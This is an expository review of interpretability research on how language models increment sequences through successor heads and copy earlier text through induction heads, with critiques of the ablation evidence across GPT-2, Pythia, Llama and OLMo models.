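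Edits towards a smaller digit face a different problem, which Gould and colleagues call a greater-than bias. Besides promoting the next item, a successor head tends to promote items later than its input over earlier ones. The head that Ameisen and Batson examined did the same. Suppose someone replaces the feature for 7 in the vector for "27" with the feature for 3. The vector should now represent 23, so the head should output "24". But the rest of the vector still represents a number in the high twenties, and the head suppresses numbers below that. Among numbers ending in 4, "34" therefore has the advantage over "24".

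Gould and colleagues found errors of this kind, where the head's answer was ten too high. These errors are fairly reassuring because only the tens digit is wrong. The last digit is the one the edit was meant to produce, so the mod-10 feature worked as intended. If the edits had simply damaged the vector, the wrong answers should have had many different last digits.

The errors also show that the head uses information about size that the mod-10 features don't contain. Neurons like Teplica's slow neurons could supply it, though Teplica found them in another model and didn't trace them to a successor head. The bias toward larger numbers may be useful. After 29, the last digit goes from 9 to 0, which fits 20 as well as 30. The bias would favour 30, so the head wouldn't need a separate procedure to carry the one. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a head that increments also favours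 larger numbers in general.

### The edits fail on days and letters

Gould and colleagues report that swapping mod-10 features does not steer the head on days of the week or letters of the alphabet. Tuesday is the second day if the week starts on Monday, so if such swaps worked, replacing its feature for 2 with the feature for 5 would make the head treat it as Friday and output "Saturday". The head does increment days and letters, giving "Wednesday" for "Tuesday" and "H" for "G", so it must get their positions from something that these swaps don't control.

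The mod-10 features explain much of what successor heads do with numbers, a fair part of what they do with months and, as far as the editing experiments show, nothing of what they do with days or letters. Readers often miss this exception. Gould and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference paper that mod-10 features underlie how successor heads increment across architectures and sizes, and readers can easily take this to mean that the same features explain all four domains. A successor head increments in all four, but nobody has established that it does so in the same way, which is also required for a mechanism to be input-general.

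The trouble occurs even though the order of the days is easy to find in a model's representations. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a probe built from sine waves to the embeddings of six days and used it to predict the position of the seventh. They left out each day in turn, and the probe was right six times out of seven in every model they tested. For months, it was right eleven times out of twelve. The misses were always Monday and January, or Sunday and December when the lists were reversed, so the fault seems to lie in how the probe handles the first item. But each probe was trained on other items from the sequence it was tested on, so the days could have an ordered code of their own that is unrelated to numbers.

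Another possibility is that days do use the number features but with a different numbering. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared weekday tokens with number tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. The match was very noisy in the embeddings. The unembeddings showed a strange pattern, with "Tuesday" most similar to 16 and "Wednesday" to 17. When they moved the internal result of a weekday question into an addition problem, the numbers came out consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5. In a different experiment on the same model, the numbering that worked best made Saturday 0. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model has no settled numbering because people don't have one either. They describe this part of their results as messy, but they are confident that neurons the model uses for addition also take part in the weekday task.

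If the models that Gould and colleagues studied number the days in a similarly odd way, the researchers' edits would fail even though the head reads number features. If Monday were numbered 5, Tuesday would have the feature for 6, so subtracting the feature for 2 would remove something that wasn't there and leave the real position in place. This is conjecture based on a different model, but it would be easy to test by repeating the edits with each of the ten possible starting points for the week.

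This explanation fits letters less well, because everyone agrees that A comes first. Perhaps a sequence comes to share the number features only when the training text often pairs its items with numbers. Dates often pair August with the number 8, but text rarely calls T the twentieth letter. Months would then share the features and letters would not, with days somewhere in between. No one has tested this either.

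### A separate circle for the days

The best-documented alternative for days is a circle with seven places. Engels and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small by grouping the units of a sparse autoencoder and examining the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In layer 7, the tokens for the days lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did those for the months. They found similar circles in Mistral 7B. Layer 7 comes before GPT-2 small's successor head, L9H1, so the circle is at least available to that head.

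A successor head would find a circle easy to use. To move one place around a circle with seven equally spaced points, it has to rotate by a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix, and multiplication by a matrix is what an OV circuit does. On a circle for the last digit, the step from one digit to the next is a tenth of a turn, or 36°. If the days and the digits occupy separate planes in the model's activation space, a single matrix can do both:

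$$\begin{pmatrix} R(36^\circ) & 0 \\ 0 & R(51.4^\circ) \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $R(\theta)$ rotates a plane by the angle $\theta$. A number token would be represented mostly in the digit plane, and "Monday" mostly in the day plane. The head would increment both without any shared feature, and changing the digit features in "Monday" would do nothing useful, as Gould and colleagues found. The rotation would also take Sunday back to Monday without a special rule, which counting up in base 10 can't do. This account is conjecture, because no one has shown that a successor head performs the second rotation.

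There is reason to expect such circles whether or not any head uses them. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that this symmetry is enough to put the months on a circle in word-embedding models, and find that the predicted shapes match those in large language models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. If days behave like months in this respect, their circle would also arise from the text, without the number features, and its existence would be weak evidence about what the head does. Feucht and colleagues make this point about their own model, which has a clear circle for the weekdays but doesn't seem to rotate along it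 when asked what day comes three days after Friday.

The circle may also have meaningful positions only near the seven days, rather than all the way round. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They moved the representation of a weekday around the circle in small, equal steps and measured how the later layers responded. Each step changed the response little near a day but a lot between two days. In 49,678 short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, the representations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Times of day shifted the days around the circle by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size.

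That is consistent with rotation as well as with plain storage, where each day has a separate entry. A head that rotates by a seventh of a turn goes straight from one cluster to the next without using the space in between. The clusters in Llama-3.1-8B are spaced evenly enough for this to work. The gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 44.3° to 59.8°, so a fixed turn of 51.4° would always land within about 8.4° of the right day.

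L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B could also store such short sequences item by item. Seven days and 26 letters make 33 items, and the head can carry 128 independent directions from its input to its output. It could use mod-10 features for the numbers, where sharing saves a lot of space, and store each letter separately. This would also explain the failed edits. For letters it may be the simplest explanation, since the alphabet doesn't loop and there is less reason to expect a circle.

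An experiment on days of the week could distinguish between these accounts. A researcher would erase the circle's two dimensions from each day's MLP0 vector and pass the result through the successor head. If "Monday" no longer gave "Tuesday", that would mean the head depends on the circle. If it still did, the head would be using information in the vector's other dimensions.

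## Tests of successor heads on other tasks and models

A successor head can only increment the right item if other parts of the model find that item first. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023, published 2024), Lan, Torr and Barez therefore looked for the whole circuit that GPT-2 small uses to continue a sequence, searching separately for numerals, number words and months. L9H1, the successor head from the weekday study, was in all three circuits. Xu published a second outside test in June 2026. Its results were much less consistent across three larger models, but it may not have tested the same kind of head.

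### Three overlapping circuits in GPT-2 small

Lan, Torr and Barez placed each sequence among other words. One prompt begins "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3." and ends with "Elizabeth born in". They used the same sentences for all three tasks, replacing "2" with "two" or "February", and kept the sequences between 1 and 12 so that numbers and months were comparable. They kept only prompts that GPT-2 small got right by a clear margin. They measured performance as the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item shown.

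To find a circuit, they removed heads and MLP layers one at a time, replacing each output with its average over scrambled sequences such as "8 1 4". They left a component out if the rest of the model kept at least 80% of its original performance. The resulting circuits had 14 heads for numerals, 19 for number words and 13 for months. Eight heads were in all three circuits, and 13 of the 14 numeral heads were also in the number-word circuit.

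The shared heads seem to have different roles. L4H4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, L4H4 attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. L7H11 carries information about the sequence to the end of the prompt, where L9H1 attends to the last item and promotes the next one. The evidence for these roles is mostly attention patterns, but ablation confirms that the heads matter, since removing any one of the three from a circuit reduced its performance by between 28% and 73%.

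They then ran each circuit on all three tasks, ablating everything outside the circuit. In this table, 100% is the performance of the intact model.

| Circuit | On numerals | On number words | On months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect objects | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The last row is a control, a circuit from earlier work on picking the right name to complete a sentence. It has 26 heads and all the MLP layers, so it is larger than any of the sequence circuits, but it can't continue sequences at all. The size of the sequence circuits alone therefore doesn't explain why they work on one another's tasks.

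The three circuits transfer unevenly to each other's tasks. The numeral circuit continues months better than the intact model does, presumably because it leaves out some heads that lower the right answer's score. The months circuit keeps less than half of the model's performance on numerals. Only the number-word circuit does well on all three tasks. So the tasks share part of a mechanism, but the shared part isn't enough for any of them, and number words need the most beyond it.

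To continue a sequence of number words, the model may first work out the numeral and then convert it to a word. For the prompt "six seven eight nine", the leading candidate after layer 9 was "10", and it became "ten" only in the last layer. This is a single prompt, but it fits the overlap between the circuits, since a model that works this way would need nearly all of the numeral circuit plus some more heads.

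### How much of the work L9H1 does

Lan, Torr and Barez also report a "successor score" for L9H1. In their version, a token passes if its successor is among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in the entire vocabulary, whereas Gould and colleagues require the successor to score highest within its own family. On Lan, Torr and Barez's test, L9H1 scored 87% for the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% for number words, and the average head scored about 3%. Its preference for ordinals over months was clear for "August", where its top three tokens were a fragment of "eighth", "eighth" and "ninth".

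It is therefore surprising that removing L9H1 from the full model hurt performance most on months, where it fell by 44%, compared with 30% on number words and only 9% on numerals. The large drop on months is probably due to the performance measure, which compares "September" only with "August". A head that raises "ninth" more than either month can still improve the score if it raises "September" more than "August". For numerals, other components may take over when the head is missing. Removing it from the stripped-down numeral circuit, where most of those components were already gone, reduced performance by 35%.

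Lan, Torr and Barez doubt that L9H1 does most of the incrementing even when it is present. They used the logit lens to read the model's top candidate after each MLP layer. The candidate was usually the last item in the prompt up to layer 8, and the next item in the sequence from layer 9. This switch occurred in 99.7% of numeral prompts, 97% of month prompts and 91% of number-word prompts. Removing the layer 9 MLP reduced performance by 71% to 84%, far more than removing the head did. They suggest that this MLP finds the next item and that L9H1 may only strengthen the answer or act as a backup.

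This doesn't follow, because L9H1 is in the same layer and writes to the residual stream just before the MLP reads from it. A change between the readings for layers 8 and 9 could come from the head or the MLP. The MLP may instead be lowering the logit of the last item shown, as it seemed to do in the weekday study. If it does this to "5" after "2 3 4 5", then "6" can end up with the highest logit without the MLP computing any successor, and this would count fully toward the performance measure. The same study showed that L9H1 can increment most numbers without this MLP, once its attention is on the number. It is still unknown how much of the incrementing the head does in an ordinary prompt.

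### Similar heads in Llama-2

Lan, Torr and Barez repeated the search in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and found three that mattered for all three tasks. L5H25 attends between members of an ordered sequence, much as L4H4 does in GPT-2 small. L20H17 attends to the last item and promotes the next. Its top-five score was only 33%, but the average head scored under 0.5%. Removing it from the circuits reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. Lan and colleagues could not tell what the third head, L16H0, does. These results are decent evidence that the arrangement exists in a second model, although the numeral test stopped at 9 because Llama-2 splits "10" into two tokens.

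Lan, Torr and Barez then removed each circuit's heads, 80 to 90 at a time, and gave the model new kinds of prompts. The model now failed on at least 96% of sequences that went up in steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100, and on at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. They take this as a sign that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits.

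The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. The 80 to 90 heads were chosen because the model relies on them for something, so they will include heads that help with reading any short prompt of numbers. The model can do without most randomly chosen heads. A fairer comparison would remove an equally important set of heads that the model uses for an unrelated task. The indirect-object circuit provided this kind of comparison in GPT-2 small.

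A more informative test removed only the three main heads. When asked which month comes nine months after August, the intact model answered May, but the model without these heads answered November. Of 43 such questions that the intact model answered correctly, the model got 37% wrong without these heads, compared with 13% without three random heads. On questions about dates some days ahead, the figures were 24% and 9%, and the wrong answers were often only a few days off. So the heads contribute to word problems even though researchers hadn't used such problems to find them, but the model usually still answers correctly without them.

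### Three models, three different results

Xu tested whether the same procedure would find the same kind of circuit in models from different sources, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. All three use about a billion parameters per token. OLMo and OLMoE come from the same family and were trained on similar text, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only eight of 64 alternative blocks in a layer.

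The successor task consisted of 118 prompts, each with five consecutive items, such as "3 4 5 6 7". The sequences included days, months, ordinals and the numbers from 1 to 99. Because the list of numbers is much longer than the others, 94 of the prompts were numbers. A model could score 80% by continuing every number sequence and failing on everything else, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model handles days or months.

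In each model, Xu looked for heads that attend from the last item to itself, since a successor head has to attend to the item it increments. Xu took the five heads that did this most strongly, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the drop in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Drop without the selected heads | Mean drop without random heads (± standard deviation) |
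|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | 38 points | 21 ± 30 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | 81 points | 58 ± 18 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | 2 points | 21 ± 32 points |

Removing the successor heads eliminated all of OLMo's accuracy but almost none of OLMoE's. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the previous token had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 58 points. Both groups mattered in Pythia, where removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 28 points.

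The control results make the first two drops hard to interpret. All five selected heads in OLMo are in layer 0, the model's first layer, where removing almost any five heads badly damages performance. Removing the selected heads did only 23 points more damage than removing random ones. In Pythia, removing random sets of heads produced anything from a gain of one point to a loss of 73, so the loss of 38 from removing the selected heads is not unusual. Xu acknowledges this problem and considers the result for previous-token heads in OLMoE more reliable.

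### Where a head attends and what it writes

A more basic problem is that Xu selected heads by where they attend, while Gould and colleagues define a successor head by what its OV circuit writes. Many heads attend to the current token for reasons unrelated to sequences. Some heads with a high successor score may also fail Xu's test, because a head can split its attention, as L9H1 did in the weekday prompts.

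Xu's selections suggest that the two methods find different heads. The five OLMo heads are all in layer 0, so they run before MLP0 has finished and can't read its output, which is the input used to compute the successor score. None of them can therefore be a successor head in the original sense. In Pythia 1B, the top choice gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one, so it doesn't have the pattern Xu was looking for. The five Pythia heads are all in layers 1 to 8, whereas the successor head of Pythia-1.4B is in layer 12, though the layers needn't match because these are different models. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head's successor score was eight times the runner-up's, so a selection that left it out would miss most of the succession.

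The importance of previous-token heads is also compatible with a successor head later in the model. To predict that "8" should follow "7", a model has to detect that the earlier numbers were also going up by one, and comparing neighbouring items is an obvious use for previous-token heads. Lan, Torr and Barez observed that L7H11, which feeds L9H1 in GPT-2 small, also attends to previous tokens. OLMoE might have the same arrangement, with previous-token heads that detect the sequence and another head that increments the last item. This is conjecture, but computing successor scores for OLMoE's heads would be an easy first check.

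Xu tested the same three models on three other tasks: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, choosing a year later than a given one, and recalling which city a person lives in. Across all four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model pairs had the same main cause with an effect of the same size. On the later-year task, for example, five heads accounted for 69 points of Pythia's accuracy, while random sets of heads had no effect. In OLMo, the corresponding heads changed accuracy by less than a point, though the model's preference for later years weakened. On the city task, removing the selected heads from Pythia raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%, because most of them attended mainly to the first token and interfered.

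The twelve results are less varied than Xu's summary suggests. Previous-token heads were the main cause in five of the twelve pairs, and removing them lowered performance on the city task by similar amounts in OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points). Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models in particular build on previous-token heads to do such tasks, but the evidence comes from three tasks in one model. Tigges and colleagues were more optimistic about how well circuits carry over between models, but they compared only Pythia models, which share their training text. Both findings could be right if circuits vary more between model families than within them.

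One of Xu's measurements is probably wrong. Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the name task, since it preferred the right name to the wrong one in only 57% of prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used very similar sentences and found that it did so in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. Xu chose words that are single tokens in the three larger models, but GPT-2 divides text differently, so it may have split some names into several tokens. The successor results don't involve GPT-2 small, but the likely error is a reason to want an independent replication of Xu's other results.

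### Choosing heads by their weights

Removing heads gives a much clearer result when they are chosen by what they write. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) built a table of token-to-token scores for every head in six models, including two Llama-3.1 models. They used these tables to find heads for 20 relations, such as country to capital and year to following year. Removing the heads that scored highest for the year relation cut accuracy on questions about the following year from 92% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 87%. Removing the year heads lowered accuracy on other tasks only from 83% to 79%, so the ablation had not simply damaged the model.

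The Llama-2 experiments on arithmetic lack this kind of control. Elhelo and Geva's experiment doesn't show that a single head is responsible, since they removed increasing numbers of heads, up to 150 in most of the models. It also covers only years. Still, it suggests that Xu's unclear results are partly due to how Xu selected the heads.

The looser use of the name has since spread. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, call a head "successor-like" if it attends from each item in a list to the separator just before it. They trained a small transformer to count characters by listing them first. Removing its most successor-like head cut counting accuracy from 95% to 45%, while removing other heads in the same layer left it between 79% and 94%. The head matters for counting, but they say they don't assume it increments anything. In recent papers, "successor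 head" may therefore refer to what a head writes or only to where it attends.

No published study appears to compute successor scores, in the original sense, for models released in 2025 or 2026. Shan and colleagues studied two recent models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, but measured successor-like attention only in their small transformer. Xu's study is from 2026, but its newest model dates from 2024. The evidence that successor heads occur across models therefore comes from older models, even though the test needs only a model's weights, which are public for many recent models.

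## Induction heads: copying what followed an earlier match

An induction head promotes the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Oslo" followed "lamp" earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of "Oslo" the next time "lamp" appears, even if the two words never appeared together in the training data. A successor head, by contrast, can only promote a token that its weights already link to the one it attends to. The standard definition of an induction head covers both where the head attends and what it writes, so the term is less ambiguous than "successor head" has become.

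### How two heads find the match

The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. In the sequence "lamp Oslo seven fern lamp", the repeated "lamp" is the only clue to what comes next.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's information forward. The residual stream at "Oslo" now contains "Oslo" itself and a record that "lamp" came before it.
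2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "lamp" and compares it with keys built from these records. The record at "Oslo" matches, so "Oslo" gets most of the attention. The earlier "lamp" does not match, because its own record is of whatever preceded it.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Oslo".

The matching step comes down to a product of two matrices. Write $x_j$ for the vector of the token at position $j$. The previous-token head adds $x_{j-1}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ to the stream at position $j$, and the induction head compares positions through a fixed matrix of its own, $W_{QK}$. Leaving out everything else in the stream, its attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

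$$s_{ij} = x_i\, W_{QK}\left(x_{j-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^{\top} = x_i \left(W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}\,\top}\right) x_{j-1}^{\top}$$

If the product in the last pair of brackets is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$. The dot product tends to be largest when the two tokens are the same.

The model uses "lamp" only to find the match and "Oslo" only as the token to copy, so it doesn't need to have stored the pair "lamp Oslo". The same two steps work for any pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

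A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at "Oslo" would have no information about the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by letting each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before, so that no previous-token head was needed. With this change, one-layer models developed a strong ability to use earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual.

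The account also holds up fairly well when researchers replace the real heads with idealised versions. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described doing this in two-layer models without MLP layers. Making the previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token preserved 99% of its contribution to the model's predictions. Making the induction head attend to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, preserved about 65%. Allowing matches on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points. The induction head therefore does more than exact matching, and some of what it does remains unexplained.

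Some models get the same result in a different way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that attends from the current "lamp" back to the previous "lamp" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This only works in models that add positional embeddings to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Two models can therefore pass every behavioural test for induction heads while running different algorithms.

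### Why the test uses random tokens

It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether a head is copying. "Potter" is likely to follow "Harry" whether or not the name has appeared before, and a head that merely attends to earlier words that would fit next could look like an induction head. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

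For a random block of $n$ tokens, the prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A token at position $i$ in the repeat first appeared at $i-n$, so the token to copy is at $i-n+1$. Knowledge of English is useless here, and the only way to predict the repeat is to use the original block. The pairs of neighbouring tokens are also nearly all new to the model, so a high score is direct evidence that the head works on new tokens.

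The scores are usually very high. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) measured the best head in each of eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and found scores between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. This is stronger evidence that the mechanism works across tokens than there is for successor heads, which were tested only on sequences that appeared in the model's training data. It doesn't show how much a model relies on the head when the text is not random.

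### What the 2022 study claimed, and how firmly

Olsson and colleagues also made the much bigger claim that induction heads might account for most of a model's in-context learning. They measured this learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. They studied 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers (some without MLP layers) and a series built at Anthropic that ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

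In all the models with more than one layer, the measure jumped early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A value of 0.4 means that the correct token gets roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near its start. In the larger models, the jump happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the jump. Afterwards, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. It was worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, which is the kind of error copying should produce.

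They graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes mainly from ablating heads one at a time, which was done only in the small models. In the small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. The evidence for the large models comes from 14 or 15 snapshots of each training run, with no ablations. Induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, but the paper points out that something else might explain this timing. A model might learn at that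 moment to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads would then be only one of several results.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, located the training samples that most affected induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were repetitive LaTeX, XML or code. Removing these samples (at most 10% of the data) made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form earlier, while the same changes to random samples had little effect. In-context learning moved in the same direction as the heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis linking induction heads to in-context learning. However, they changed the training text rather than the heads themselves, and repetitive text could easily also teach a model other ways of using its context.

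How much induction heads contribute to in-context learning also depends on how the term is defined. Many people use it to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite later work that credits this ability to a different group of heads, called function vector heads. Induction heads could account for most of the gain between the 50th token and the 500th and still play a small part in learning from examples.

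### What makes a model learn the rule

The size of a model seems to have little to do with when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models under many settings and checked the results against models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found that the heads begin to form after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

training tokens, where $B$ is the number of passages in each training step and $C$ is the length of a passage in tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and adding the number of parameters did not significantly improve the fit. Doubling the number of passages per step, for example, means that the heads appear after about 1.5 times as many tokens. This is some of the best evidence that induction heads are a regular product of training and not an accident of one model.

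Induction heads don't form under all conditions. When passages had 16 tokens or fewer, none formed in a billion tokens of training. Nor did any form when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. In experiments with artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues found that their formation depended most on how often pairs recur and how reliably the same token follows when the first token of a pair comes up again.

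Variety in the training data matters as well as repetition. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on 64-token strings, each containing a stretch of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice. They then tested it on strings with a different mix of tokens and a repeated stretch of 25 tokens. For roughly the first 2,000 steps, the model learned only which tokens were common, which did not help on the new strings. Its errors then fell abruptly on both kinds of string. A one-layer model never learned more than which tokens were common.

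In another version of the experiment, the repeated stretches came from a fixed pool. With fewer than about 740 stretches in the pool, the model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. If the pool was small enough, it memorised the stretches instead. So a model may not learn a mechanism that works on any token, even when the architecture and task are ideal for it.

### A shared channel between the heads

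When copying suddenly emerged in the two-layer model, Song and colleagues saw the product of the two heads' matrices change as the theory predicts. Large values appeared along its diagonal, as in a multiple of the identity matrix. The directions in which the previous-token head mostly writes had also lined up with the directions from which the induction head mostly reads.

A large model has many previous-token heads and many induction heads, in different layers. They could work in pairs, each with its own code for "the token before this one was lamp", or they could all use the same code, so that any previous-token head could supply any later induction head. Song and colleagues tested this in ten models: GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and eight models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Falcon, Mistral, OLMo and Pythia families. The prompts were blocks of random tokens repeated three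 times, and the models had to predict the third copy.

In one experiment, shuffling the $W_{QK}$ matrices among a model's induction heads, so that each head matched tokens with another head's matrix, lowered the probability of the right token only slightly. If the heads used private codes, the shuffle should have ruined copying. Replacing the matrices with ones from random heads outside the group reduced the probability far more. Shuffling the OV matrices among the previous-token heads gave a similar result.

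In the other experiment, Song and colleagues looked for the shared code. They combined the $W_{QK}$ matrices of the induction heads and extracted the few directions that these matrices read from most strongly. They kept 50 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 and about 5% in the other models. They then edited the quarter of each model's heads with the highest induction scores. Copying accuracy fell a little when these heads could use only the chosen directions to decide where to attend, and collapsed when they could use everything except those directions.

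These results help explain why copying extends to unfamiliar input. A shared channel that carries "what came before" in the same format for any token lets heads work together on sequences that were not in the training data. The evidence covers only copying and a few closely related tasks, but Song and colleagues conjecture that models combine heads through shared subspaces more generally.

They also tested whether models need induction heads on more natural prompts. Models had to work out who received an object in a short sentence, or label words as sports, plants or animals after seeing 20 labelled examples. Removing 50 induction heads made little difference. But when the researchers replaced the names or labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "Anna" became something like "&^", removing the same heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. It seems that the models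 can usually fall back on what they know about names and categories, and depend on copying when that knowledge doesn't apply. (Induction heads also play a part in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the task with names.)

Results on school mathematics problems were less clear. The models saw ten worked solutions and then had to write one. Removing 250 induction heads from Llama-2-70B, about 5% of its heads, cut accuracy from 59% to 1%, compared with 50% after removing random heads. Removing 100 induction heads from Llama-3-70B did not lower its accuracy, but removing 250 cut it from 89% to 51%. A written solution reuses numbers from earlier steps, so the models plausibly need to copy. But the random heads may have been less useful for every task, a weakness shared by the Llama-2 experiments on arithmetic and sequence continuation.

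### Copying words instead of tokens

Induction heads can do more than copy exactly. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the random-token test and also helped with translation. When the model was translating a sentence into German, the head attended to the English or French word whose translation should come next. Another head handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, even when other lines shared a word with the current one. These were only a handful of examples. The translation head was also weak at literal copying, with a copying score of 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that specialised in it.

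Translation is awkward for a mechanism that copies one token at a time, because a word may have three tokens in French and two in English. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models have separate heads for copying whole words, and looked for these heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

Their test used words and names that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which might become "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed the word after a sequence of random tokens, then repeated the sequence, stopping just before "waxwing" would appear again. They saved each head's output at that point and patched it into the model as it processed a sequence without the word. A head that copies one token should make "w" more likely. If the patch also makes "ax" more likely one step later, after "w" is added, the head has probably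 passed on the whole word. A head's concept copying score is the average increase for the second token across 1,024 such words. Its token copying score is the average increase for the very next token when random strings replace the words.

The two scores were uncorrelated, and most of the top heads on one were not among the top heads on the other. The largest effect any head had on the second token of a random string was at most a third of the largest effect for real words, so the concept-level heads, which copy words, aren't simply copying several tokens at once. When the next word is "windowpane", which the model splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token-level heads attend to "window" and concept-level heads attend to "ane". Earlier research suggests that models collect a word's meaning at its last token, so a head would need to attend there to copy the meaning.

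Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group and had the models copy or convert lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept-level heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Removing the token-level heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left the tasks involving meaning largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either group can copy them. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but in Pythia-6.9b the effect of removing token-level heads was less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, which a token-level head can copy whole.

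Feucht and colleagues also asked the damaged models to copy whole sentences. With its top 32 token-level heads ablated, Llama-2-7b started to paraphrase. It changed "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" to "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a list comprehension, a shorter way to write the same operation. These are selected examples, and the researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because doing so produced this effect without stopping the copying altogether. Still, a general loss of ability would be more likely to produce errors than a fluent rewording.

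Token-level heads can copy any string, including nonsense, but only verbatim. Concept-level heads work across languages and wordings, but only on meaningful text. When a model repeats an ordinary English sentence, the output doesn't show which group produced it, so a researcher who tested only such sentences could easily mistake the two groups for one mechanism.

### Heads that copy any token, but not at any distance

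Copying also depends on more than the induction head. Saldaña Ulloa ablated the highest-scoring induction head in each of the small models and measured how much worse they became at completing a repeated sequence. This hurt performance clearly more than removing random heads did in OPT-125m and Pythia-160m, and somewhat more in Pythia-410m. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or statistically insignificant. That may be because GPT-2 models have other induction heads that compensate for the missing one, since Song and colleagues used ten induction heads in the smallest GPT-2.

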